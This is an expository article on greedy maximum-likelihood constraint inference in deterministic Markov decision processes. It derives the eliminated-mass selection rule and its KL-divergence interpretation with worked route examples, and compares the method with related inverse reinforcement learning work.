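# Greedy maximum-likelihood constraint inference in deterministic Markov decision processes

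## Inferring what a demonstrator was not allowed to do

Constraint inference is the problem of working out what an agent could not or must not do from how it behaves. For example, an observer who knows that a person is crossing a room to reach a door expects them to walk in a roughly straight line. If that person and the next few people all curve to one side halfway across and then return to that line, the observer can reasonably conclude that something is lying in the middle of the floor, even without seeing it.

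Greedy maximum-likelihood constraint inference reaches that conclusion by calculation. The observer starts with a model of the agent's surroundings and goal, compares the behaviour it predicts with the behaviour observed, and adds prohibitions to the model one at a time until they account for the difference. Scobee and Sastry (2019) introduced the method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. One of their two tests was almost exactly the case above. Sixteen volunteers walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor, and the algorithm had to find the obstacle from their paths.

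A cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the practical use of inferring constraints. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the lower one is quicker, but an expert takes the upper bridge because a lion is sitting on the lower one. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion will take the lower bridge and come to harm. If it had inferred from the expert's detour that the lower bridge was prohibited, it would have avoided that bridge without knowing about the lion. An observer who infers constraints this way typically learns what is prohibited but not why.

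### States, actions and constraints

The observer's model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to describe a decision problem that unfolds over several steps. It has a finite set of states (such as the square of floor the walker is standing on), a finite set of actions available in each state (such as step north or step east), a rule for which state comes next, and a distribution over starting states. It also has a reward, a number for each state-action pair that measures how well the choice serves the agent's goal. For the walker, the reward might be minus the distance covered, so shorter walks score higher. The MDPs here are deterministic, meaning each action in each state leads to exactly one next state.

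A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards optionally discounted. Trajectories have a maximum number of steps, called a finite horizon, so only finitely many exist. A demonstration is a trajectory the observer has seen the agent follow. The method assumes that every demonstration satisfies all the true constraints.

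A constraint is a set of state-action pairs that may never occur in a trajectory. Scobee and Sastry illustrate this with a car. A general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit rules out every state in which the car travels above 100 km/h. Each of those states gives a *state constraint*, which contains every pair with that state. If a particular engine cannot deliver more than 4 m/s², each higher acceleration gives an *action constraint*, which contains every pair with that action. A *feature constraint* contains every state-action pair with a given property, such as crossing a solid white line.

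The legal speed limit and the engine's physical limit both become the same kind of constraint. We can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether a driver is forbidden to go faster or unable to.

If every state and action has its own feature, equal to 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise, then state and action constraints are special cases of feature constraints, and the observer can compare all three kinds on one scale. Larger constraints are unions of smaller ones. The 100 km/h limit, for instance, is the union of the one-state constraints for all speeds above it.

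Adding a constraint to the model means deleting the forbidden actions from each state, while the rewards and the layout stay the same. A state constraint deletes every action in its state. An agent who arrived there would have nothing left to do, so any trajectory that visits the state counts as invalid. In a deterministic MDP, the agent knows where each action leads and will not step into such a dead end, so Scobee and Sastry also delete the actions leading into it, and repeat this step until nothing more changes. Forbidding one state can therefore close off others. For example, if the last square of a one-way corridor one square wide is forbidden, the square before it has no exit, so it is closed off too, and so on back to the corridor's entrance.

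### How probable each trajectory is

A detour is evidence of an obstacle only if the observer has some idea how often the agent would have wandered that way regardless. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the distribution that Scobee and Sastry use. For a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ),

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z if ξ is allowed, and P(ξ) = 0 if it is not.

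The partition function Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all allowed trajectories within the horizon, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how closely the agent sticks to maximising reward. At β = 0 the agent picks each allowed trajectory with equal probability, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the trajectories with the highest reward.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the room has only three routes: a straight one of 4 steps and a 5-step detour on either side. Each step has a reward of −1.

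| β | Straight route | Each detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.045 |

At β = 1 a walker takes one of the two detours 42% of the time, so a single detour is weak evidence that the straight route is forbidden. If ten people cross independently, the probability that all ten go round is about 0.0002 if the straight route is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden. At β = 3 the walker chooses more carefully and takes a detour only 9% of the time when the straight route is allowed, so a single detour is much stronger evidence. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing β, so Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward and drop it from their notation.

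The name comes from the principle that Ziebart and colleagues used to derive the formula. Many distributions over trajectories match the average features of an agent's behavior, such as the miles of motorway driven or the number of left turns. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it adds no preference that the data do not support. In a deterministic MDP, this gives the exponential form above. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and probability grows exponentially with reward.

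This model suits agents who are roughly but not perfectly rational, because every allowed trajectory keeps some probability, even one where a person dawdles or misjudges a corner. Ziebart and colleagues designed it for noisy data. They fitted it to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing way of learning from the same drivers. I think these modest gains support the formula as a decent rough description of how people choose routes.

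The formula's probabilities also depend on how many routes there are, even when some are nearly identical. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. Models that assign probabilities junction by junction give the lone path a half and the other two a quarter each, which Ziebart and colleagues regard as a defect. *LESS is More* (2020) makes the opposite complaint. If a person is choosing between one route on the left and an equally good one on the right, adding two near-copies of the right-hand route cuts the exponential formula's probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25, although the person's choice has hardly changed. This matters on a grid, where dozens of step orders can amount to the same walk, because the probability of crossing a given area depends partly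 on how the modeller drew the squares. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a broader objection, that random noise does not cover all the ways in which people fall short of the optimum. Someone who takes a longer route out of habit, for example, will take it repeatedly rather than at random.

### Generic and baseline models

The nominal model is the observer's MDP, including its reward, before any inferred constraints are added. Scobee and Sastry distinguish two kinds. A *generic* nominal model is deliberately broad, like the car model with its 500 km/h, and its reward comes from a simple, standard task such as reaching the goal quickly or saving energy. A *baseline* nominal model describes one particular system as it was when the observer understood it well. Its reward can be fitted to data on the agent's earlier behaviour.

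For the walking experiment, Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and fitted a baseline distance-based reward to people crossing the space with no obstacle in it. They then ran constraint inference on the walks around the obstacle, looking only for state constraints because they assumed that nothing limited how the volunteers could move.

When the observer starts from a generic model, an inferred constraint shows how this car and this road differ from cars and roads in general, whereas with a baseline it shows what has changed since the earlier data. The fitted reward may already reflect a pillar that was in the room all along, so the observer should not count on inferring the pillar as a constraint.

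### Where the method came from

Constraint inference is a branch of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem in 1964, asking which function a given control law optimises. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it for MDPs, asking which reward makes a given policy optimal. The answer is never unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Much of the later work, including that of Ziebart and colleagues, is about how to choose among the possible rewards.

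Most of this work explains behaviour by rewards alone. The walker's detour then becomes a dislike of the middle of the room, which a large enough reward can outweigh. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is a problem. Suppose the shortest path passes through some state and earns 10, the next best path avoids that state and earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the state (the survey leaves the size general, and 1.5 is one value that works) explains this choice, since it lowers the first path's reward to 8.5. But in a new task where the safe path earns only 8, the agent with the learned penalty goes through the state, even if it contains a pedestrian, because 8.5 is more than 8. An agent with a learned constraint still stays out.

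Scobee gives the same motive in his dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020): rewards can describe behaviour that people discourage, but not behaviour that must not happen. He had already worked on learning what human supervisors consider safe, but that approach yielded information only when a supervisor thought the robot was doing something unsafe. Learning from safe, successful demonstrations avoids this drawback.

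Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already solved part of this problem in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's cost function, the dynamics, and the start and goal. Their algorithm samples trajectories that have a lower cost than the demonstration and break no known rule. The demonstrator would have taken one of these if it were allowed, so each must break some unknown rule. The algorithm then searches for a set of unsafe cells that intersects every lower-cost trajectory but none of the demonstrations. For imperfect demonstrators, it needs an assumption about how far from optimal they might be.

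Usually more than one set of unsafe cells fits the demonstrations. A 5-by-5 grid has 2²⁵ possible sets, about 33.5 million. In one example from Chou and colleagues, four demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle cut that to 256, and the lower-cost trajectories cut it to 3. No further task on that grid could have distinguished those three. Chou and colleagues offer two ways to proceed. The cautious one keeps only the cells that are unsafe in every set that fits, which under suitable conditions guarantees that they are unsafe. The other lets the user supply an "energy" function that scores the sets, for instance by favouring smooth shapes.

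Scobee and Sastry objected that this gave the user no way to choose a scoring function. They used the maximum-entropy distribution to score constraints instead. If all candidate constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the most probable one is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. This is the constraint that removes the most probability from the expected trajectories without ruling out a demonstration. The cautious option in Chou and colleagues can certify a cell as unsafe, whereas Scobee and Sastry's ranking gives only the best-supported guess, and its accuracy depends on the nominal reward and the exponential formula.

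Constraint inference has since become a field of its own. Liu and colleagues treat the deterministic case with a finite list of states as its simplest setting, and they survey extensions to continuous states, random transitions, scarce demonstrations, unknown rewards and multiple agents. Anwar and colleagues, for example, kept the likelihood objective but trained a neural network to predict which state-action pairs are allowed, so the observer no longer needs a list of states or a known transition rule.

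## Choosing the constraint that removes the most probability

An observer who has collected some demonstrations wants to know which constraints the agent was most probably following. Call a possible set of constraints C and the set of demonstrations D. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / P(D).

P(C) is the prior, the probability of C before the observer sees any demonstrations. P(D | C) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent bound by C would produce these demonstrations. P(D) is the same for every C, so it doesn't affect which C is most probable given D. Scobee and Sastry also assume the same prior for every C under consideration, so the most probable constraints are the ones with the highest likelihood, which is why the method's name includes "maximum likelihood".

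### From the likelihood to the eliminated mass

The exponential formula supplies the likelihood. Assume that the N demonstrations are independent, so one person's walk doesn't influence the next person's. Their joint probability is then the product of their separate probabilities. If they all obey C,

P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × exp(R(ξ₂)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

where Z(C) is the partition function summed over only the trajectories that C allows. If even one demonstration violates C, its probability is zero and so is the whole product.

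The numerator depends only on the rewards of the demonstrations, which the observer already knows. C affects only whether the product is zero and how large Z(C) is. To maximise the likelihood, the observer therefore applies the compatibility condition, discarding every C that any demonstration violates, and chooses the remaining C with the smallest Z(C).

Finding the smallest Z(C) turns out to be the same as finding the largest eliminated mass. Let Z be the partition function of the current model, and let p be the total probability, under that model, of the trajectories C would forbid. Each of those trajectories has probability exp(R)/Z, so together they account for pZ of the sum. Taking them out leaves

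Z(C) = Z − pZ = Z(1 − p).

Suppose a candidate constraint is compatible with the demonstrations and rules out trajectories with total probability p. Adding it leaves the rewards of the remaining trajectories unchanged but multiplies the normalizing constant by 1 − p, so the probability of each remaining trajectory rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The likelihood of N demonstrations rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)^N, so the best compatible candidate is the one with the largest p.

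If the candidate were not off limits, (1 − p)^N would be the chance that all N demonstrations missed it by luck. For the ten people who all walked round the middle of the room, this is the 0.0002 given earlier. Choosing the largest p therefore means choosing the candidate that all the demonstrations were least likely to miss by luck.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, follow the same two steps when actions have uncertain outcomes. They discard the constraint sets that the demonstrations violate, then pick the remaining set with the lowest ratio of new partition function to old. In a deterministic MDP with a single starting state, that ratio is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the constraints remove.

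The idea is older than constraint inference. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum studied how people learn a concept such as "healthy levels" of insulin and cholesterol from a few examples of healthy patients. Each hypothesis is a rectangle on a chart of the two measurements. If the examples are assumed to be a random sample from the rectangle, a rectangle of area A gives n examples a likelihood of 1/Aⁿ if it contains them all and zero otherwise. Among rectangles that contain all the examples, smaller ones therefore have higher likelihood, and the ratio between the likelihoods of a smaller and a larger rectangle grows exponentially with n. Replacing A with Z(C) gives the constraint likelihood, except for the reward terms in the numerator.

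Tenenbaum also points out that the preference for small hypotheses disappears if something unrelated to the concept determined which examples the learner saw, because every hypothesis that fits the examples then has the same likelihood. The same is true of demonstrations. If a researcher kept only the recordings in which people passed close to a camera on the left-hand wall, the empty middle of the floor would result from that selection and would not be evidence of an obstacle.

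### Six routes and two demonstrations

This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers. Every route to the goal crosses one of the places a1, a2 or a3, and then either b1 or b2. Under the nominal model, an agent crosses a1, a2 and a3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and b1 and b2 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The two choices are independent, so each route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two places. The observer sees two demonstrations, a2–b2 and a3–b2.

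| Route | Nominal model | After forbidding b1 | After also forbidding a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1–b1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| a1–b2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| a2–b1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| a2–b2 (demonstrated) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| a3–b1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| a3–b2 (demonstrated) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The candidates are the five places. The demonstrations pass through a2, a3 and b2, so the compatibility condition rules those out. Of the remaining two, a1 has an eliminated mass of 0.5 and b1 has 0.6, so the rule selects b1. This removes three routes and makes the other three 2.5 times as probable, since 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

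The observer then repeats the calculation on the current model, which now includes the constraint on b1. Only a1 is still compatible. In the nominal model, a1 accounted for 0.5 of the probability, but 0.3 of that was on the route a1–b1, which the first constraint removed. The remaining 0.2 is out of a surviving total of 0.4, so p is again 0.5. Using the current model avoids counting the route a1–b1 twice, whereas adding the two original masses would give 1.1.

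Forbidding a1 doubles the probability of each of the two remaining routes. The constraints have now removed 0.8 of the original probability mass, so each demonstration is five times as probable as it was at the start. The probability of a2–b2 has risen from 0.12 to 0.60, and that of a3–b2 from 0.08 to 0.40. The probability of seeing both has risen from 0.0096 to 0.24, a factor of 25.

### What the demonstrations contribute

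In that example, the two demonstrations served only to remove a2, a3 and b2 from the list. The 0.6 and the 0.5 came from the model, so the observer could have computed them before either demonstration.

The choice therefore doesn't depend on how often people take each route. With a hundred more walks along a2–b2 and a3–b2, the method would still select b1 and a1 in the same order. It would also do so with 99 walks along a3–b2 and one along a2–b2, even though the final model predicts 60% on a2–b2. Forbidding places cannot correct that mismatch, because people use both routes.

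A single new route, however, can change the answer. If one person in a thousand goes a1–b2, a1 is no longer a candidate and the observer selects b1 alone. Scobee and Sastry stress that the method can learn a constraint only if no demonstration violates it. If a walker cuts across a forbidden corner once, or a sensor mistakenly places them there, the method cannot learn that constraint.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, had earlier used a score that tolerates some violations. They infer rules about whole trajectories and compare how often the demonstrations satisfy a rule with how often random actions would. A rule that nine demonstrations in ten satisfy can still score highest if random actions rarely satisfy it. When all the demonstrations satisfy a rule, their likelihood becomes the one derived above, with random actions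 in place of the nominal model. The rule then makes each demonstration 1/q times as probable, where q = 1 − p is the probability that random actions satisfy it.

More demonstrations make the result more secure, even when they don't change the ranking. If b1 and a1 are compared as single explanations, each demonstration that avoids both favours b1 by a factor of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. After two demonstrations, b1 is ahead by about 1.6 to 1, and after ten by about 9 to 1. This matters to an observer who doesn't accept the uniform prior. If they initially had reason to think a1 was three times as likely as b1 to be the forbidden place, they would still prefer a1 after four demonstrations and switch to b1 at the fifth.

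Because p comes entirely from the model, the demonstrations can't correct it if it is wrong. Suppose unconstrained people would cross b1 only 10% of the time, not the 60% the model predicts. Two demonstrations would then both miss b1 with probability 0.81, so the misses would be unsurprising even without a constraint. Under the observer's model, that probability is 0.16, and b1 still ranks first among the candidate constraints.

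### Why the list of candidates matters

The derivation so far does not determine which constraints the observer should consider. Scobee and Sastry show that considering every possible set of state-action pairs gives a useless answer, because the best choice is then always to forbid every pair that no demonstration used.

Forbidding another state-action pair that no demonstration uses can only lower Z(C) or leave it unchanged, so it never makes a demonstration less probable. In their simulated test, Scobee and Sastry use a 9-by-9 grid on which the agent can move in eight directions, which gives at most 648 state-action pairs. Suppose the observer has seen one walk of eight steps. Forbidding the other 640 pairs maximizes the likelihood of that walk, giving it a probability of 1 and any variation on it a probability of 0.

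The uniform prior does not prevent this. Giving every subset of the 648 pairs equal probability is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide whether each pair is off limits. The observer therefore expects about half of them to be off limits before seeing anyone move, which few people would believe about a room.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with three maps of forbidden regions that all fit the same demonstrations. A barrier across the central row explains why the agent took extra steps to reach its destination. Barriers along the top and bottom rows explain very little, because the agent had no particular reason to go there. An observer free to choose any set of regions would include all of these.

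Maximum likelihood also favours the strictest explanation in much shorter lists of candidates, whenever one candidate contains another. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several nested rules fit the same demonstrations, the tightest scores best. McPherson and colleagues find the same for limits on risk, where the agent may take an action only if its chance of landing in a dangerous state is no higher than a set level. Lowering a limit never reduces the likelihood as long as the demonstrations still satisfy it, so they set each limit as low as the demonstrations permit. If the riskiest move anyone made had a 10% chance of landing in a certain square, their method normally infers a limit of 10%, although the demonstrator might have accepted 20%.

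People generalise more broadly than maximum likelihood would. In Tenenbaum's experiment, six subjects each saw between 2 and 50 dots on a screen and guessed the rectangle that the dots came from, over 216 trials. Maximum likelihood would put the edges at the outermost dots. The subjects drew larger rectangles, and went further beyond the dots when the dots were few or widely spread. Tenenbaum reproduced this pattern by averaging over all the rectangles that fitted, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking the single best one.

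The same averaging can be done for the six routes, where four sets of forbidden places fit the two demonstrations. With a uniform prior, their probabilities are 3% for no constraint, 11% for a1 alone, 17% for b1 alone and 69% for both. So the maximum-likelihood answer, that both places are off limits, has nearly a one in three chance of being wrong even if every assumption holds. After ten demonstrations that avoid a1 and b1, its probability is 99.9%. The selection rule returns the same two constraints in both cases and doesn't report how probable they are.

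Later work often describes the aim as finding few constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the goal as recovering "the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert data". The likelihood alone favours the largest set that fits, so the preference for a small one needs another source. Scobee and Sastry discuss three possible sources: a library of plausible constraints, a penalty on size, and a list of single elements.

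### A library of plausible constraints

An observer who knows the system can write down plausible constraints in advance. For a road, these might be the usual speed limits, a no-overtaking rule and a ban on crossing a solid line. In 2018, Scobee, David McPherson and others built a library of such constraints for their work on human supervisors. They used reachability theory, which works out the states a system can get into, to calculate a family of sets that a supervisor would probably consider unsafe.

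This worked well in an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. A robot had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava and, if it stepped in water, dry off before recharging. The robot was not given the drying rule. The researchers wrote a small grammar that generates rules from the colours of the tiles, which gave them 930 candidates. From five demonstrations, their algorithm found exactly the missing rule in about 95 seconds, using 172 evaluations of how often random actions would satisfy a candidate. If the pool had included every possible set of trajectories, the tightest rule would have been to follow one of the five demonstrated trajectories. Success depended on a grammar that could express the right rule and left out most of the overly specific ones.

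A library can also include large, complicated candidates, such as the whole outline of a piece of furniture. But the observer has to anticipate the real constraint. If it isn't in the library, the rule still returns whichever compatible entry removes the most probability.

The spacing of the library's entries also affects which constraint the rule picks. Suppose the entries are speed limits and the fastest demonstration reaches 97 km/h. If the library has a limit at every multiple of ten, the rule picks 100, which is a plausible legal limit. If it has one at every whole number, the same demonstrations lead the rule to pick 97, which is just the speed of the fastest car.

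### A penalty on size

The alternative is to allow any combination but charge for each part of it. Scobee and Sastry suggest measuring size by the number of minimal constraints in the set, meaning single states, actions or features. They don't write out a formula. Liu and colleagues do, and choose C to maximise

ln p − α|C|,

where |C| is the size of the set and α is the charge for each element. In the route example, forbidding both places scores −0.22 − 2α and forbidding b1 alone scores −0.51 − α. The observer picks both if α is below about 0.29, and otherwise only b1.

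Oddly, some constraint always scores better than none in this version, however large the penalty, because forbidding nothing gives p = 0 and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The trade-off also doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, although ten people avoiding a place is much better evidence than two.

Both problems go away if the penalty enters through Bayes' rule, as a prior that makes each extra element less plausible by a factor of e^α. The observer then maximises

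−N ln(1 − p) − α|C|.

With α = 3, each element has a prior probability of about 5% of being forbidden, which is more believable than 50%. On the six routes, two or three demonstrations that avoid a1 and b1 are not enough to justify any constraint. A fourth justifies forbidding b1, and a fifth justifies forbidding both.

Anwar and colleagues use a penalty of this general kind with their neural network. For each trajectory in a sample, they subtract an amount that grows as the network's score for "allowed" falls below 1, which discourages the network from ruling out more than it needs to. They also transferred constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot to a robot of a different shape and to a copy of the first with two disabled legs. With constraints from two comparison methods, the receiving robots broke no real constraints but earned less reward than robots trained without constraints.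 Anwar and colleagues conclude that those methods had forbidden too many state-action pairs. Their own constraints allowed expert-level performance. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to this result, because the methods differ in other ways and the researchers didn't test theirs without the penalty.

The main difficulty on a finite MDP is the number of possible constraint sets. The 9-by-9 grid has 81 states, eight actions and three features, which give 92 minimal constraints and about 5 × 10²⁷ possible sets. Scobee and Sastry note that the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the MDP and may make a direct search impossible.

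### Single elements, added in turn

Scobee and Sastry take a simpler approach and use the 92 minimal constraints as the candidates. The observer selects the compatible one with the largest p, adds it to the model, recomputes p for the rest and selects again, as in the route example. The observer compares at most 92 candidates in the first round and 91 in the second, and would make at most 4,278 comparisons in total even if it went through the entire list.

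The observer doesn't need to guess the shape of an obstacle, because a large one can be built up square by square. There is also no size penalty to set. Choosing one element at a time can miss the best combination, but the resulting shortfall in probability removed is bounded. The list can also favor broad features. A feature that covers forty squares is compared with single squares on p alone, so it has an advantage if no demonstration touches it.

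Adding single elements still tends towards forbidding everything the demonstrations didn't use. In the route example, a1 and b1 were the only places the demonstrations hadn't used, and both were off limits after the second round. On the grid, enough rounds would close every unvisited square that had any chance of a visit under the model. But the unused elements are now added in order, starting with those that account for the most missing behaviour, so the observer can stop before reaching the ones that account for almost none.

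## What the choice means in terms of KL divergence

To decide when to stop adding constraints, an observer needs to measure how far the model's predictions are from what people did. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It also gives a second way to understand the selection rule, because the candidate constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely also brings the model closest to them.

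### Measuring the mismatch

Let P(ξ) be the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ, and Q(ξ) the probability that the model gives it. The KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(ξ) ln( P(ξ) / Q(ξ) ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. In words, take the ratio of the observed share to the predicted probability, take its logarithm, and average over the demonstrations. The result is zero if the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise.

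In the earlier room with three routes, the model at β = 1 gives the straight route a probability of 0.576 and each detour 0.212. Suppose half the people take the left detour and half take the right. For each detour, the ratio of the observed share to the model's probability is 0.5/0.212, or 2.36, so the divergence is ln 2.36 = 0.858. If the observer forbids the straight route, the model gives each detour a probability of 0.5 and the divergence falls to zero.

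The order of the two distributions matters. With the demonstrations first, a route that nobody took adds nothing to the sum. It raises the divergence only by taking probability away from the routes people did take. With the model first, the divergence is infinite if the model allows any route that nobody took, so the observer couldn't use it to compare models that still allow such routes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the same obstacle in training language models on answers marked right or wrong. The divergence from a model to a target that allows only right answers is infinite as long as the model has any chance of giving a wrong one.

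### Only one term depends on the constraints

Write P_D for the distribution of the demonstrations and P_C for the model with constraints C. For any trajectory that C allows, the exponential formula gives ln P_C(ξ) = R(ξ) − ln Z(C). Substituting this into the definition splits the divergence into three terms:

D(P_D ‖ P_C) = −H(P_D) − R̄ + ln Z(C).

H(P_D) is the entropy of the demonstrations, −Σ P_D(ξ) ln P_D(ξ), which measures how spread out they are. It is zero if everyone takes the same route and ln 2, about 0.693, if people split evenly between two. R̄ is the average reward of the demonstrations. Adding a constraint changes neither quantity.

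That leaves ln Z(C). A compatible candidate with eliminated mass p multiplies the partition function by 1 − p, so it changes the divergence by ln(1 − p), which is negative. The KL drop is therefore exactly

−ln(1 − p).

A candidate constraint that removes probability p lowers the divergence by an amount that grows with p, so the candidate that removes the most probability lowers it the most. But if a candidate forbids a demonstrated trajectory, the model gives that trajectory probability zero and the divergence becomes infinite. An observer who minimises the divergence therefore doesn't need to impose the compatibility condition separately.

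The earlier example has six routes, each crossing one of a1, a2 and a3 and then b1 or b2, with one demonstration each of a2–b2 and a3–b2. It gave probabilities but no rewards, so let each route's reward be the logarithm of its nominal probability, which makes Z equal to 1 at the start. The terms are then as follows.

| Model | −H | −R̄ | ln Z(C) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −0.693 | 2.323 | 0 | 1.630 |
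| b1 forbidden | −0.693 | 2.323 | −0.916 | 0.714 |
| b1 and a1 forbidden | −0.693 | 2.323 | −1.609 | 0.020 |

Forbidding b1 removes 0.6 of the probability and lowers the divergence by −ln 0.4 = 0.916. Forbidding a1 then removes half of what is left and lowers the divergence by −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The last row appears to be off by 0.001 because of rounding. If the observer forbade a2 instead, half the demonstrations would become impossible and the divergence would be infinite.

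The drops in KL divergence add up across rounds, but the eliminated masses do not. The two drops here sum to 1.609, which is −ln 0.2, the drop from removing 0.8 of the original probability at once. Since KL divergence can't be negative, the total drop can't exceed the starting value of 1.630, however many constraints the observer adds.

*Toric invariant theory for maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2020) states the general link between likelihood and KL divergence: for n observations, the log-likelihood of a model equals −n times the divergence from the data to the model, plus a constant that is the same for every model. So any method that maximises likelihood over a set of models also minimises this divergence. Adding a compatible constraint is an unusually simple change because it makes every demonstration more likely by the same factor, whereas adjusting a reward can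 make some demonstrations more likely and others less likely.

### How far a constraint moves the model

The quantity −ln(1 − p) has a second meaning. Compare the model just after adding a constraint with the model just before. The probability of each remaining trajectory has risen by the same factor, 1/(1 − p), so the average logarithm of the ratio is −ln(1 − p). Therefore

D(new model ‖ current model) = −ln(1 − p).

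The KL drop is also how far the constraint moves the model's predictions. Putting the two results together gives

D(demonstrations ‖ current) = D(demonstrations ‖ new) + D(new ‖ current).

In the first round of the route example, this is 1.630 = 0.714 + 0.916.

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, compares this identity to Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. The steps from the current model to the new one and from the new one to the demonstrations correspond to the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. The comparison has limits, since KL divergence is not a true distance and changes if the two distributions are swapped. For an arbitrary convex set of distributions, Csiszar proves only an inequality, in which the left-hand side can exceed the sum. Equality holds here because a constraint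 imposes a single linear condition, that the probabilities of the forbidden trajectories sum to zero.

The identity holds for any demonstrations that obey the constraint. If both people had gone a1–b2, the divergence would have started at 1.609, and forbidding b1 would have lowered it to 0.693, the same drop of 0.916.

Adding a constraint is therefore the same as conditioning the current model on the agent obeying it. The new model gives the probabilities the observer would already have assigned to a person who happened not to cross b1. If a2–b2 was 1.5 times as likely as a3–b2 before the constraint was added, it still is afterwards.

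An observer could obey the constraint in other ways, for example by predicting that everyone will take a1–b2. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about forcing a language model's output to satisfy a hard rule. A model that always produced one acceptable sentence would satisfy the rule but badly distort the original distribution. Of all the distributions that satisfy the rule, the one given by conditioning has the smallest KL divergence to the original. For the six routes, the conditioned model has a divergence of 0.916 to the nominal model. Splitting people evenly over the three remaining routes gives 0.987, and sending them all along a1–b2 gives 1.609.

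For each candidate constraint, the method finds the smallest change to the model that enforces it. It then picks the compatible candidate for which this change is largest. This choice makes sense under the method's assumptions because, by the identity, a compatible constraint brings the model closer to the demonstrations by exactly the distance it moves the model.

Adding a constraint leaves the relative probabilities of the allowed trajectories unchanged, but it can change the probabilities of individual steps well before the person would reach the forbidden place. Suppose a person has eight equally good routes, four through a left door and four through a right door, so they pick each door half the time. If three of the left-hand routes cross a forbidden square, one left-hand and four right-hand routes remain, and the probability of picking the left door falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

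Software that forces a language model to produce valid output often works one word at a time instead, blocking the invalid continuations and rescaling the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that each such step has a divergence of −ln Z, where Z is the probability of the valid continuations, and that the expected sum over the steps is the divergence for the whole output. Each step has the same formula as the KL drop, but blocking step by step can give different predictions from conditioning on the whole route. In the example with the doors, blocking the three routes only after the person has entered would leave the left door at 0.5 and put all of that probability on its one remaining route. The divergence from the result to the original model would be 0.693, compared with 0.470 for conditioning on the whole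 route. The constraint method conditions on the whole route, which better describes a person who knows about the forbidden square before choosing a door.

### An earlier score that allows for violations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had also arrived at a KL divergence in their work on inferring rules about whole trajectories, but they maximise theirs. Let s be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule and q the probability that random actions satisfy it. For N demonstrations, the logarithm of their score is N times

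s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)).

This is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability s and one with probability q. If every demonstration satisfies the rule, s is 1 and the expression becomes −ln q, which is the KL drop with q = 1 − p. Maximising the expression therefore minimises the remaining divergence. The two methods differ in how they treat violations and in their starting model.

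The two methods treat violations differently because they update their predictions differently. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues multiply the probability of every trajectory that satisfies the rule by s/q, and of every trajectory that breaks it by (1 − s)/(1 − q). If one demonstration in ten breaks the rule, the updated model expects a violation a tenth of the time. The additive identity still holds, because fixing the probability of satisfying a rule at 0.9 is a linear condition, just as fixing it at 1 is. Scobee and Sastry in effect set s to 1 for every candidate, so a single violation makes the divergence infinite.

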